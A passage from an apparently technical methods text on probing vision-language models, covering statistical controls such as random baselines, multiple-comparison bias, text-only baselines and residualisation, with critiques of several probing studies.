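*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied this to BERT, using probes that predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The input already contains much of the information needed for the prediction, and some of it survives random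 layers, as it did in those that Alain and Bengio probed.

Visual properties have the same problem, since colour is close to the pixel values. In a VLM, what the control tests also depends on which part is randomised. Randomising only the language model and keeping the trained vision encoder tests whether the language model made the property easier to read. Randomising the encoder too shows roughly how much a probe can read almost directly from the pixels.

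A trained model may encode a property even if a probe on it scores no higher than a probe on an untrained model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was only 20.6 for the untrained network, compared with 31.4 for ELMo, so the probe on the untrained network seems to have relied more on recognising individual words.

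### Small samples: the Winoground probes

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent test items is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 5 percentage points for 100 items, 3.5 for 200 and 1.6 for 1,000. A result within two standard errors of guessing is weak evidence for any conclusion.

Winoground has 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions made of the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) used it to probe two models from 2019, LXMERT and UNITER, in *Why is Winoground Hard?* The probe received the model's output vectors for a correct and an incorrect image-caption pairing and had to pick the correct one. They trained it on 300 items and tested it on the other 100. As a control, they flipped the labels of a random half of the items. They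 repeated everything with 11 random seeds and reported the lowest and highest accuracy.

| What the probe had to choose between | Model | Real labels (%) | Half the labels flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs for one caption | LXMERT | 49.0–54.5 | 42.2–58.5 |
| Two photographs for one caption | UNITER | 53.5–59.5 | 44.0–54.8 |
| Two captions for one photograph | LXMERT | 48.5–51.8 | 48.2–57.2 |
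| Two captions for one photograph | UNITER | 52.2–55.0 | 44.2–54.5 |

Diwan and colleagues conclude that the vectors may not contain what the task requires, but add that another probe might still find it. Their caution is justified because their probe, a four-layer network with 1,024 units per hidden layer, had over two million weights for 300 training items and may have overfitted. UNITER's 59.5% might be a real effect, but it is less than two standard errors above guessing if each test item counts once. The ranges across seeds don't settle this, because they leave out the variation that comes from which 100 items were in the test. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since both models predate the VLMs that generate answers with a large language model.

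### Five models and a correlation of 0.98

*Cosine Misleads* uses even fewer items: 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in cluttered photographs, with hidden states of 2,048 entries. It compares five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each trained to produce extra vectors, called latents, before it answers. Training pulls the latents towards the vectors of the relevant part of the image. The paper tests whether the answer can be read from the latents.

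Linear probes were trained to predict the correct letter, using five-fold cross-validation. The questions were divided into five parts, and each part served once as the test set for a probe trained on the other four. The names in the table are model versions.

| Version | Probe on the state that produces the answer (%) | Probe on the last latent (%) | Probe on the averaged question tokens (%) | Model's own answers (%) |
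|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 69.1 | 32.5 | 54.4 | 70.2 |
| N-LVR | 66.0 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| D-LVR | 64.9 | 33.0 | 62.2 | 69.6 |
| P-LVR-2 | 50.2 | 35.6 | 47.0 | 57.1 |
| P-LVR-3 | 48.7 | 34.6 | 43.9 | 57.1 |

The study gives the chance level as 25%, but A is the correct letter in 71 of the 191 questions, so always answering A scores 37%. Four of the five probes on the latents score lower. This strengthens the study's conclusion that the latents contain little information about the answer.

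The skew in the real labels weakens its control, though. The researchers gave each question a random letter, with all four equally likely, so the expected accuracy on these labels is 25%. A probe that had learned only to answer A would therefore appear to have a selectivity of 12 points. Shuffling the real labels would have preserved their frequencies and reduced this problem.

There are also signs of overfitting. For three of the five versions, the probe on the answer state had a higher test loss than always predicting the overall letter frequencies would give, so it must often have been confidently wrong. Each probe had about 153 training questions, and the penalty was fixed at C = 1. Tuning the penalty might well have helped.

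Across the five versions, the probe's accuracy on the answer state correlates with the model's accuracy at r = 0.98. But the points form two clusters, three near 70% and two at 57%, and any measurement that separates these clusters will produce a high correlation. Among the top three alone, the correlation is about 0.01. Three points are far too few to rule out a relationship, but the 0.98 clearly comes from the difference between the clusters.

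The researchers call the correlation descriptive. It stays at 0.97 or above when any one version is left out, which is unsurprising because both clusters remain. Resampling the models' scores on the 191 questions gives an interval from 0.69 to 0.99, but the same five models appear in every resample. The result supports the modest claim that the two versions that produce their latents in stages answered worse and that the correct letter was harder to read from them, but it can't support a general law relating probe accuracy to model accuracy.

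The probe on question tokens is meant to control for the question's text. It has a correlation of 0.90 with model accuracy, and the researchers report that the answer state still has a correlation of 0.93 after adjusting for this probe. However, question tokens that follow the image can also carry visual information, so the probe does not isolate the effect of the text.

### The best of many layers and positions

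Probing studies often train hundreds of probes and report the best one, which may score well by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this study, reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights, where some of the many measurements correlate with a sentence's sentiment by chance.

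Suppose a researcher reads 8 positions at 32 layers, which makes 256 probes, and tests each on the same 200 two-way items. None of the hidden states contains the label. Each probe has an expected accuracy of 50% and a standard error of 3.5 points. The largest of 256 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.8 standard errors above the mean, so the expected accuracy of the best probe is

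50 + 2.8 × 3.5 ≈ 60%.

A score of 60% on 200 items would look convincing on its own. The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of independent, useless probes.

| Number of probes | 200 test items | 1,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 12 | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| 36 | 57.5% | 53.3% |
| 256 | 60.0% | 54.5% |

Real probes are not independent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes, and all the probes are scored on the same test items. The expected best score would be 56.6% if the 256 probes behaved like 20 independent ones, and 50% if they were all identical.

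The diagram study by Yoshida and colleagues is exposed to this bias. For each layer, they choose the image patch with the best accuracy on the test diagrams and compare that accuracy with plain chance. For a two-way property, each test set has 200 diagrams. They average over several test sets but pick the best patch within each set first, so averaging doesn't remove the bias. The extra answer "not present" has the opposite effect, because it pulls a useless probe's accuracy below 50%. A score slightly above 50% at the best patch is therefore hard to interpret.

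The size of this bias varies a lot. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured it in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on the test set instead of the validation set raised the reported score by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it changed whether an inner layer beat the output layer. Some of the difference may not be bias, because validation and test recordings can come from different people, and different layers may suit them. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 layers per model, found average differences of only 0.001 to 0.019.

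### Choosing without the test set

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer and position on validation data, as with the penalty, and then score only the chosen probe on the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its layer by cross-validation within the training data, keeping paired items together, so the choice cannot bias the test scores.

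If there are too few items for three separate sets, nested cross-validation can test on every item without letting it influence the settings of the probe it tests. With 200 items split into five parts, the researcher sets aside one part of 40 and runs an ordinary cross-validation on the other 160 for each combination of layer, position and penalty. The researcher trains a new probe on all 160 items using the best combination and tests it on the 40, then repeats the process for the other four parts and averages the five scores.

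The average over random splits estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, which may differ between splits. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this procedure on 444 programming tasks with 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13. With that much variation, it would be a mistake to claim that code correctness first becomes readable at layer 30.

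A researcher who has already picked the best of many probes on the test items can still run a permutation test, provided that it repeats the selection. One shuffles the labels, trains probes at every layer and position again, picks the best and records its score. After B rounds,

p = (1 + number of rounds that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1).

If the best real probe scores 61% and 30 of 199 rounds with shuffled labels reach 61% or more, p is 31/200, or 0.155, and the result could easily be luck. Shuffling only at the winning layer would compare the best of 256 probes with a single probe, which would make noise look significant. When several questions share a photograph and a label, their labels have to be shuffled together. A small p-value still doesn't rule out a leak from the question.

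### Intervals that resample images

How much wider an interval should be when questions share photographs depends on how closely their results agree. Take 200 test questions about 40 photographs, five for each. If the probe always gets all five right or all five wrong, there are really only 40 results, and the standard error near 50% is 7.9 points instead of 3.5. More generally, with m questions per photograph and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same photograph, the standard error grows by a factor of

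√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With five questions and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1.5 and the standard error is 5.2 points.

Bootstrapping by photograph gives a confidence interval for the probe's accuracy without a formula. The researcher draws 40 photographs at random from the 40 in the test set, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy on all the questions about the drawn photographs, counting a photograph's questions again each time it is drawn. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the accuracies form the interval. To compare the probe with a baseline, the researcher computes both accuracies on the same draws and finds the interval of their difference, which is usually narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.

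The variation between cross-validation folds is a poor measure of the uncertainty in a probe's accuracy. *Cosine Misleads* reports 69.1 ± 2.2% for one probe, based on the spread of five folds, while the formula for independent items gives a standard error of 3.3 points for 191 questions. Five folds are too few to estimate a spread well, and their training sets overlap. Bootstrapping the test items also leaves out the variation due to the choice of training items, because it keeps the trained probe fixed. With a few hundred training items, it is worth repeating training and testing on several random splits to see how much the result depends on which items the probe learned from.

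## Checking whether the question text alone predicts the label

A probe can pass every control in the previous section without using the image. The hidden states of the question tokens and the last token can contain information about both the image and the question, and the question's wording alone is often enough to predict the answer.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of bananas, 90 yellow and 10 green, and asks the same two questions about each.

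| Question | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the banana yellow? | 90 | 10 |
| Is the banana green? | 10 | 90 |

A probe that uses only the colour word in the question can answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second and be right 90% of the time, even though half of the 200 answers are "yes" and the chance level therefore appears to be 50%. A real probe that scores 92% may have got the 180 typical items right from the wording and only 4 of the 20 exceptions right from the picture.

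To balance the data, the researcher can keep the 10 photographs of green bananas and pair each with a photograph of a yellow banana in a similar setting. This gives 20 photographs and 40 items, and each question has 10 "yes" and 10 "no" answers. A probe that uses only the wording now scores 50%.

The image alone can also predict the answer. For example, a dataset might pair photographs of streets with the questions "Is there a car?", "Is there a person?" and "Is there a bicycle?". On a busy street all three answers tend to be "yes", and on an empty one they are all "no". If half of the streets are busy, each question is equally likely to have either answer, so a text-only baseline scores 50% and doesn't reveal the problem. A probe that detects only how busy the street is would still score close to 100%. To prevent this, each photograph needs questions about things that are there and things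 that are not.

### Baselines that use only the text

The first check is to train a classifier on the text alone, using the same labels and data split as the probe. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count how often each word occurs and give rarer words more weight. The classifier should receive all the text given to the VLM, including any answer options. If the probe uses hidden states from a generated answer, the classifier's input should include that answer too. Even the position of a word in a generated caption can predict the label.

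A classifier trained on word counts can miss much of what the question text reveals about the label. It ignores word order, so "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?" give it identical inputs. It also learns only from its training questions. If none of them mentions flamingos, it can't use that word to answer "Is the flamingo pink?" But the VLM learned in pretraining that flamingos are pink, and its hidden states may reflect that.

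The second check therefore uses the VLM itself. The researcher runs it on the same questions without the images, extracts the hidden states from the same layer and token, and trains a new probe on them. Applying the old probe to these hidden states is less informative, because it could fail only because they differ from the ones it was trained on. If the new probe does as well as the original, the original probe's score is not evidence that the hidden states contain visual information.

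A low score is harder to interpret, because a VLM that receives no image may be about to reply that it cannot see one, which can push other information out of the last token. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects to such tests in general because removing an input changes the task, so the result mixes the model's reliance on that input with its reaction to an unusual prompt. Replacing the image with a plain grey one of the same size at least keeps the number and position of the tokens the same. A degraded photograph still contains visual information, so it is not a substitute. Reducing image resolution hardly changed accuracy across the 14 models that Kang and colleagues tested.

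It also helps to report the original probe's accuracy on the items that the text-only baseline gets wrong. In the banana example, these are the 20 exceptions, and a probe that uses only the wording would score zero on them. Because these items were selected for the baseline's errors, accuracy on them is not comparable with accuracy on the full test set, but a score well above zero shows that the probe uses something the baseline lacks.

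### Changing the image and keeping the question

The third check replaces the image in the prompt with one from another item and applies the trained probe without retraining it. If the probe's output still matches the original label, the probe was probably relying on the question text.

Random image swaps are weak for this purpose because they often leave the correct answer unchanged. In the unbalanced banana data, a random swap changes the answer only about 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The researcher should pick a new image for which the question still makes sense but has a different answer. If the new image shows a street, the question refers to a banana that isn't there, and the probe's output may change for that reason alone.

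Swapping the image cannot detect the problem with the busy streets, because a probe that reads only how busy the street is will follow the new image and appear to succeed. The fourth check is an image-only baseline. The researcher can train a probe on the image tokens when they come before the question, or give every image the same neutral prompt. A high score means that the image predicts the label without the question. This is the desired result for a label such as "colour of the bus", but it is a warning sign when the labels are answers to varied questions. A low score may only mean that the probe missed something, for example because averaging the image tokens diluted a small object.

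The fifth check is to compare items with identical questions but different images, so that the wording cannot separate the labels. When one answer is much more common, AUROC is a better measure here than accuracy. A probe that uses only the question gives every image paired with that question the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 however unequal the classes are. This check needs no new hidden states, but it needs many images per question and does not rule out visual shortcuts such as the background. If the answer options differ between images, the text is not constant and may still predict the label.

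### Removing what the text predicts

The sixth check, called residualising, removes from the hidden states whatever correlates with the text and trains a new probe on the rest. In one version, the researcher fits a linear regression that predicts text features from the hidden state and deletes the directions the regression uses. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4) and the text features depend only on the first entry, the residual is (0, 4). A probe that still works on the residuals must be using something other than what was removed.

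The result depends on the choice of text features. If they miss part of what the wording reveals, that part can remain in the residual. The method can also remove visual information that lies along the same directions as the text, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the original probe relied on wording.

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this method on models that process video, sound and text together. They wanted to know what happens inside a model when a question contains a false detail. They collected 500 film clips of one to five minutes and had a language model write four questions about each clip: a normal visual question, a normal audio question, and a misleading version of each.

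The misleading version changes only one detail of the premise. For one clip, the original question asks what colour dress a woman in the doorway is wearing when a man faces someone in a maroon polo shirt. The misleading version describes the shirt as blue. Besides four ordinary answers, the model can choose option E (a visual detail in the question is incorrect) or option F (an audio detail in the question is incorrect).

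Seven of the eight open-weight models rarely objected, choosing the correct option of the two for at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio details. Qwen3-Omni rejected 72.8% and 23.6% respectively, but it also rejected many normal questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the last token to tell misleading questions from normal ones, keeping all questions about a clip in the same fold. Excluding one model with near-perfect scores, the best visual probe reached 86.0%, for Qwen2.5-Omni. This is less impressive than it sounds because the negative class contained all the normal questions, including the audio ones. There were twice as many negatives as positives, so always answering "normal" would score 66.7%. The audio questions were also easy negatives, because a probe can recognise a question about sound without checking the premise.

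In a stricter comparison, the probe had to distinguish normal visual questions from misleading ones, with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy for Qwen2.5-Omni was 79.4%. A probe with that accuracy on visual questions and perfect accuracy on audio questions would score 86.3% on the first task, so recognising the type of question could explain the whole difference in accuracy.

A classifier using only word counts scored 73.4% on visual questions and 71.4% on audio questions. Although the questions in each pair differ in a single detail, their words help predict the label because the language model that wrote them tended to reuse certain words. Its instructions illustrate the swap by changing a red jacket to a blue one, and in all three visual examples that Nguyen and colleagues print, the false colour is blue. Three examples are weak evidence, but a classifier that treated "blue" as a sign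 of a false detail would have got all three right.

To remove the influence of the text, they took these steps:

1. They converted each question into a vector of 384 numbers with sentence-BERT, a small text model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.
2. On the training clips, they fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) that predicts this vector from the hidden state. Its weights form a table W.
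3. They used a singular value decomposition of W to find the directions in the hidden state that the regression uses. With these directions as the columns of V, the residual is h − VVᵀh.
4. They trained a new probe on the residuals of the training clips and tested it on the residuals of the held-out clips.

The table shows the stricter probes before and after this procedure, in percent.

| Model | Visual probe | Visual, text removed | Audio probe | Audio, text removed |
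|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 82.8 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 67.7 |
| OmniVinci | 80.4 | 78.9 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 79.4 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 81.2 | 78.7 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 78.8 | 76.7 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 83.4 | 79.8 | 66.9 | 65.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Word counts | 73.4 | – | 71.4 | – |
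| Sentence-BERT | 66.8 | – | 57.3 | – |

For every model except Baichuan, the residualised visual probes beat word counts by 3 to 7 points. The audio probes did worse than word counts for all seven models, even before residualisation. They therefore provide little evidence that the models detected the false detail, though they don't show that the models missed it. Nguyen and colleagues also consider the audio evidence weaker.

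The visual margin is uncertain because the text features that were removed came from the weaker of the two text baselines. Sentence-BERT vectors predict the label with 66.8% accuracy and word counts with 73.4%, so some information in the words is either missing from the vectors or not extractable by a linear classifier. Some of that information may have remained in the residuals. Removing the text features lowered accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points, either because the text contributed little or because the procedure left much of it in place. If a classifier trained on the residuals could detect particular words, such as "blue", that would show that text information remains. Choosing the layer by its cross-validation accuracy also slightly favours the probes, which matters when the margin is 3 points.

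A probe might also detect that a premise is implausible in general, without comparing it with the clip. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a carefully tuned text classifier is the control that would strengthen their result most. Another good test would be to run the models on the questions without the clips and probe again, since this would include whatever the models know about plausible scenes.

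A probe score of 99% on a subtle task is usually a reason to look for a bug. Probes on Baichuan-Omni-1.5 were nearly perfect at layer 2, and Nguyen and colleagues left the model out of some of their summary figures. They attribute the scores to the video and audio encoders, whose outputs they call trivially separable. But the normal and misleading questions are paired with the same clip, so the encoder outputs should be the same for both. Something else must distinguish the two classes, perhaps a difference in how the prompts were formatted or how the hidden states were extracted.

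Finally, they used the probe's signal to adjust the model's answers. They trained a small neural network on 500 items to estimate the probability that a question is misleading, and raised the scores of options E and F when this probability was high. On the remaining 1,500 items, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on normal and on misleading questions) rose from a mean of 38.0% to 53.0% over the eight models. Accuracy on misleading questions rose from about 11% to 54%, while accuracy on normal questions fell from about 65% to 52%. When they limited the loss on normal questions to 3 points, balanced accuracy still rose by 9.9 points.

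The correction shows that the signal can improve the answers, but not that it comes from the video. The network's input was the original hidden states, which still contained the text information. A classifier that had learned to associate certain words with wrong answers could have raised the same two options and might also have improved the score. Repeating the correction with a word-count classifier in place of the network would show how much the hidden states add.

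### When the label depends on an answer without the image

The labels in *Senses Wide Shut* come from the question. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) derived labels from how the model behaves when the image is missing, which creates a less obvious leak. VLMs sometimes confidently answer a question about an image they have not received, a behavior the paper calls a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues asked whether models also answer as if the image were missing when it is present, and whether a probe can detect this.

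The answer alone does not reveal this, so they ran each question with and without the image and labelled it by comparing the two responses:

- **Mirage-like:** both responses give the same answer and use similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
- **Non-mirage-like:** the response without the image expresses uncertainty or states that the question needs the image. A search for typical phrases detects this.
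- **Ambiguous:** the model answers confidently without the image, but the response with the image differs. They left these items out.

As a control for wording, GPT-4o-mini rephrased each question four times. If the five versions included at least one mirage-like and one non-mirage-like case, one of each formed a contrastive pair. Both members of a pair have the same image and nearly the same question. A second dataset, with all the labelled examples, does not control for wording.

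They started with three models and four benchmarks. They dropped GLM-4.6-flash because it gave too few non-mirage responses on three of the benchmarks, and MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, because it produced too few overall. This left two models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 VLM with 32 billion parameters, and three benchmarks, VQA-RAD (radiology questions), MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA (both multiple-choice). They also dropped the vision encoder and the projector, where no probe found a signal.

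They trained two main kinds of linear probe. The single-example probe reads the hidden states from the run with the image. The difference probe reads

Δh = h(with image) − h(without image).

The text baseline is a naive Bayes classifier trained on the model's responses. It adds up the evidence from individual words and word pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent for probes trained on the contrastive pairs, with the output of whole layers as input.

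| Model and benchmark | Contrastive examples | Words of the response | Single-example probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 98 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 18 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 222 | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 314 | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 202 | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

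The single-example probes beat the text baseline by 1 to 13 points. The comparisons used at most 100 test items and as few as 18 training examples, so the smaller margins are weak evidence of a real difference. Ben-Levi and colleagues also tried three ways of averaging the hidden states over tokens and reported the one with the best test accuracy, which favours the probes.

On the second dataset, the text baseline did better than the single-example probe in every comparison. For example, with Qwen on MMMU-Pro, the baseline scored 81.5% and the probe scored 65.1%. The contrastive pairs made the label harder to guess from the response.

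The difference probes score far higher, but they have an easier task. A non-mirage label means that the model, without the image, wrote something like "I cannot see an image". The difference probe receives hidden states from a run without the image. If these include the tokens of that response, as the description of the method suggests, the probe has access to the text that determined the label. Even if they don't, they may show that the model is about to write it. The text baseline lacked this information because it was trained on responses written with the image. A classifier trained on the responses written without the image would be close to perfect, since the labels came from searching those responses for phrases. The 97.4% is therefore not evidence about how the model processes an image it is given.

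The single-example probes avoid this problem but share a subtler one. Both versions of a question in a contrastive pair use the same image, which cannot affect the response without the image anyway. One version must therefore be non-mirage-like because of its wording, or by chance if the model samples its responses. For example, a rephrasing that mentions "this scan" might make the model more likely to detect that no scan is there, and a probe on the run with the image could succeed by picking up on that phrase. The right baseline is a classifier on the questions themselves, or a probe on the model's hidden states for the question without the image, before it starts to respond. A classifier on the words of the response with the image is a poor substitute for either.

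Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model guesses from the text, and in the other, it builds false visual content internally. Their main evidence is that probes did better on VQA-RAD, where most questions need the image, than on the other two benchmarks. They present the distinction as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weak. When they trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that did not, accuracy stayed between 58 and 61%.

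### Measuring the language prior of a dataset

Researchers can detect some of these problems before training a probe. A dataset's language prior is what one can guess about its answers from the questions alone. They usually measure it by giving a model the questions without the images and scoring its answers. This captures what the model has already learned, but not what a classifier could learn from patterns in the dataset. A probe could learn those patterns because it is a classifier trained on that data.

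Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the test set's own questions, options and correct answers, using five-fold cross-validation to score it on held-out questions. The improvement over the same model before fine-tuning estimates how much the model learned from the dataset's text. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, it reflects how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

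| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (visual skills) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding.)

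The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates. Both measurements are useful, as the results on MMMU show. Training on MMMU's text barely improved the model, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, presumably from general knowledge. A VLM also has general knowledge, so a probe on its hidden states could do well on MMMU without any visual information, and a word-count baseline might not reveal this.

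The gains depend somewhat on the method. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave such answers the credit expected from a random guess. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would have come from learning the answer format. Keeping questions about the same scene together lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. A small gain is only a lower bound, since a stronger model might find more patterns. Text-only tests also can't detect shortcuts that involve the image.

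Fine-tuned VLMs also learn these patterns. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions built like those in VSI-Bench, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. They then removed the 54% of the benchmark that was easiest to guess. The trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. Removing the same number of questions at random did not change the gap between the two scores on average.

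The same procedure works for a probing study, with the probe's label in place of the answer. The blind model should use the same data split as the probe, so that both have the same chance to learn from related items.

Ben-Levi and colleagues measure the language prior for each question separately, with what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

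The model sees no image in either case. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, the questions in MMMU-Pro made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable, and those in VQA-RAD made it about a third less probable. The comparison is not quite fair if the multiple-choice questions include their options, because showing the model the options makes all of them more probable, including the wrong ones.

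### Varying the question over the same images

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that varies the questions asked about each image. The researchers took 540 images with their original questions from 21 public datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. Three of these start from the original question or from simpler questions about what is visible, and Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone.

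All eleven VLMs did worst on this fourth kind of question. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. The drop tended to be smaller when a new question included more of the original text. Singla and colleagues see this as a first sign that models rely on text when they can.

The drop of 27 or 40 points probably occurred because the new questions are harder. Losing textual clues cannot account for it, because the original questions were not answerable from the text either. In the paper's own control, six open-weight models without the images answered only 1 to 9% of the questions correctly, and 5 to 9% of the original ones. An AI rater gave the questions written from the image alone an average difficulty of 4.07 out of 5, against 2.50 for the originals. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the answers to the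 questions written from the image alone, which suggests that Gemini often could not answer its own questions.

The low scores without images are still good evidence that these models could not guess the answers, at least when they had to write them out, but they do not rule out patterns that a trained classifier could find. The wording of the questions might raise the accuracy of a "yes" or "no" probe on the same images, so the benchmark would need a test like Brown and colleagues' before anyone used it for probing.

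### Separating image and text when they disagree

Besides checking whether the text could explain a result, one can measure how strongly the text and the image each influence the model's answer. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) does this with 2,765 questions, each with an image and a text passage that support different answers. In one example, the question is what colour the sky is, the passage describes it as grey, and the photograph shows it blue.

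They call their measurements probes, but no classifier is involved. Each one is the log-odds that the model itself assigns to the two answers, so a positive number favours the passage's answer and a negative one favours the image's. They measured it four times: with the question only (π), with the passage added (s_T), with the image added instead (s_V), and with both. Subtracting the question-only score gives the evidence from each source,

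e_T = s_T − π and e_V = s_V − π,

and they predict the score with both sources as

β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π,

where the weights β_T and β_V are fitted for each model and dataset.

Suppose the question alone gives a score of −0.5, because skies are usually blue. Adding only the passage to the question gives 2.5, and adding only the image gives −2.5, so the passage contributes 3.0 and the image contributes −2.0. With both weights at 1, the predicted score is 3.0 − 2.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the model should answer "grey". If the passage's weight is only 0.6, the predicted score is 1.8 − 2.0 − 0.5 = −0.7, so the model should answer "blue".

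Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on items where they degraded at most one of the two sources, by blurring the image or replacing words in the passage. They then predicted the scores on new items with both degraded. For four VLMs with roughly 3 to 10 billion parameters, the formula explained 69 to 86% of the variation. A rule that follows only the more confident source did much worse, so the models seem to combine both sources.

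On undamaged inputs, the passage supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, which is unsurprising because the passage states its answer outright. Two of the models still gave the image more weight. A model can therefore follow the text in most cases without giving text more weight than the image.

The method needs only the model's output scores, and the question-only score measures the language prior for each item. A researcher could use that score to pick test items for a probe, keeping those where the question alone favours neither answer or favours the wrong one. The method applies only when the researcher can name two competing answers in advance. Because it measures the model's output, it cannot show what a probe reads from the hidden states.

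## Comparing the probe with the model's own answer

Probes often recover a fact that the model gets wrong in its own answer. In the diagram study by Yoshida and colleagues, probes could read an arrow's direction even though the model's answers were no better than chance. In the driving study, a probe could tell apart the blinkers that InternVL3.5 confused. The usual measure of this difference is the probe-answer gap, which is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own answers on the same items. If a probe correctly identifies the colour of 90% of traffic lights and the model correctly identifies 65%, the gap is 25 percentage points.

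A probe sometimes outscores the model's own answers because the model encodes a fact but does not use it, which is what many researchers infer from the gap. The gap also grows when the probe has an easier task than the model, has learned from labels the model never received, or is exempt from a scoring rule that lowers the model's score.

### Three studies with large gaps

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) asked VLMs simple questions about shapes, such as whether two circles overlap. Linear probes on the vision encoders of two small VLMs did better than the models' own answers, and the paper concluded that the language models had the information but failed to put it into words.

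*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six tasks with four VLMs that differ mainly in their vision encoder. Training had changed only the projector, so the encoder inside each VLM was identical to the stand-alone version. In one task, the model sees two photographs of the same scene. The first has a dot marked REF, the second has four dots marked A to D, and the model must say which of the four marks the same point as REF. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took its vector for the patch at REF and picked whichever of the four dots had the most similar vector. The table below gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four encoders.

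| Task | Chance | Direct readout of the encoder | VLM's answers | VLM's answers with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 25 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Same part on two similar objects | 25 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Parts with the same function | 25 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Which picture matches in art style | 50 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
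| Which image shows a different object | 25–33 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

The VLMs did little better with the picture than with a blank image, and on two tasks they did slightly worse. They also chose each answer letter at about the same rate in both conditions. On the third task they scored well below chance, which suggests that a preference for certain letters, or replies the scoring could not parse, lowered their scores in addition to any failure to compare the parts.

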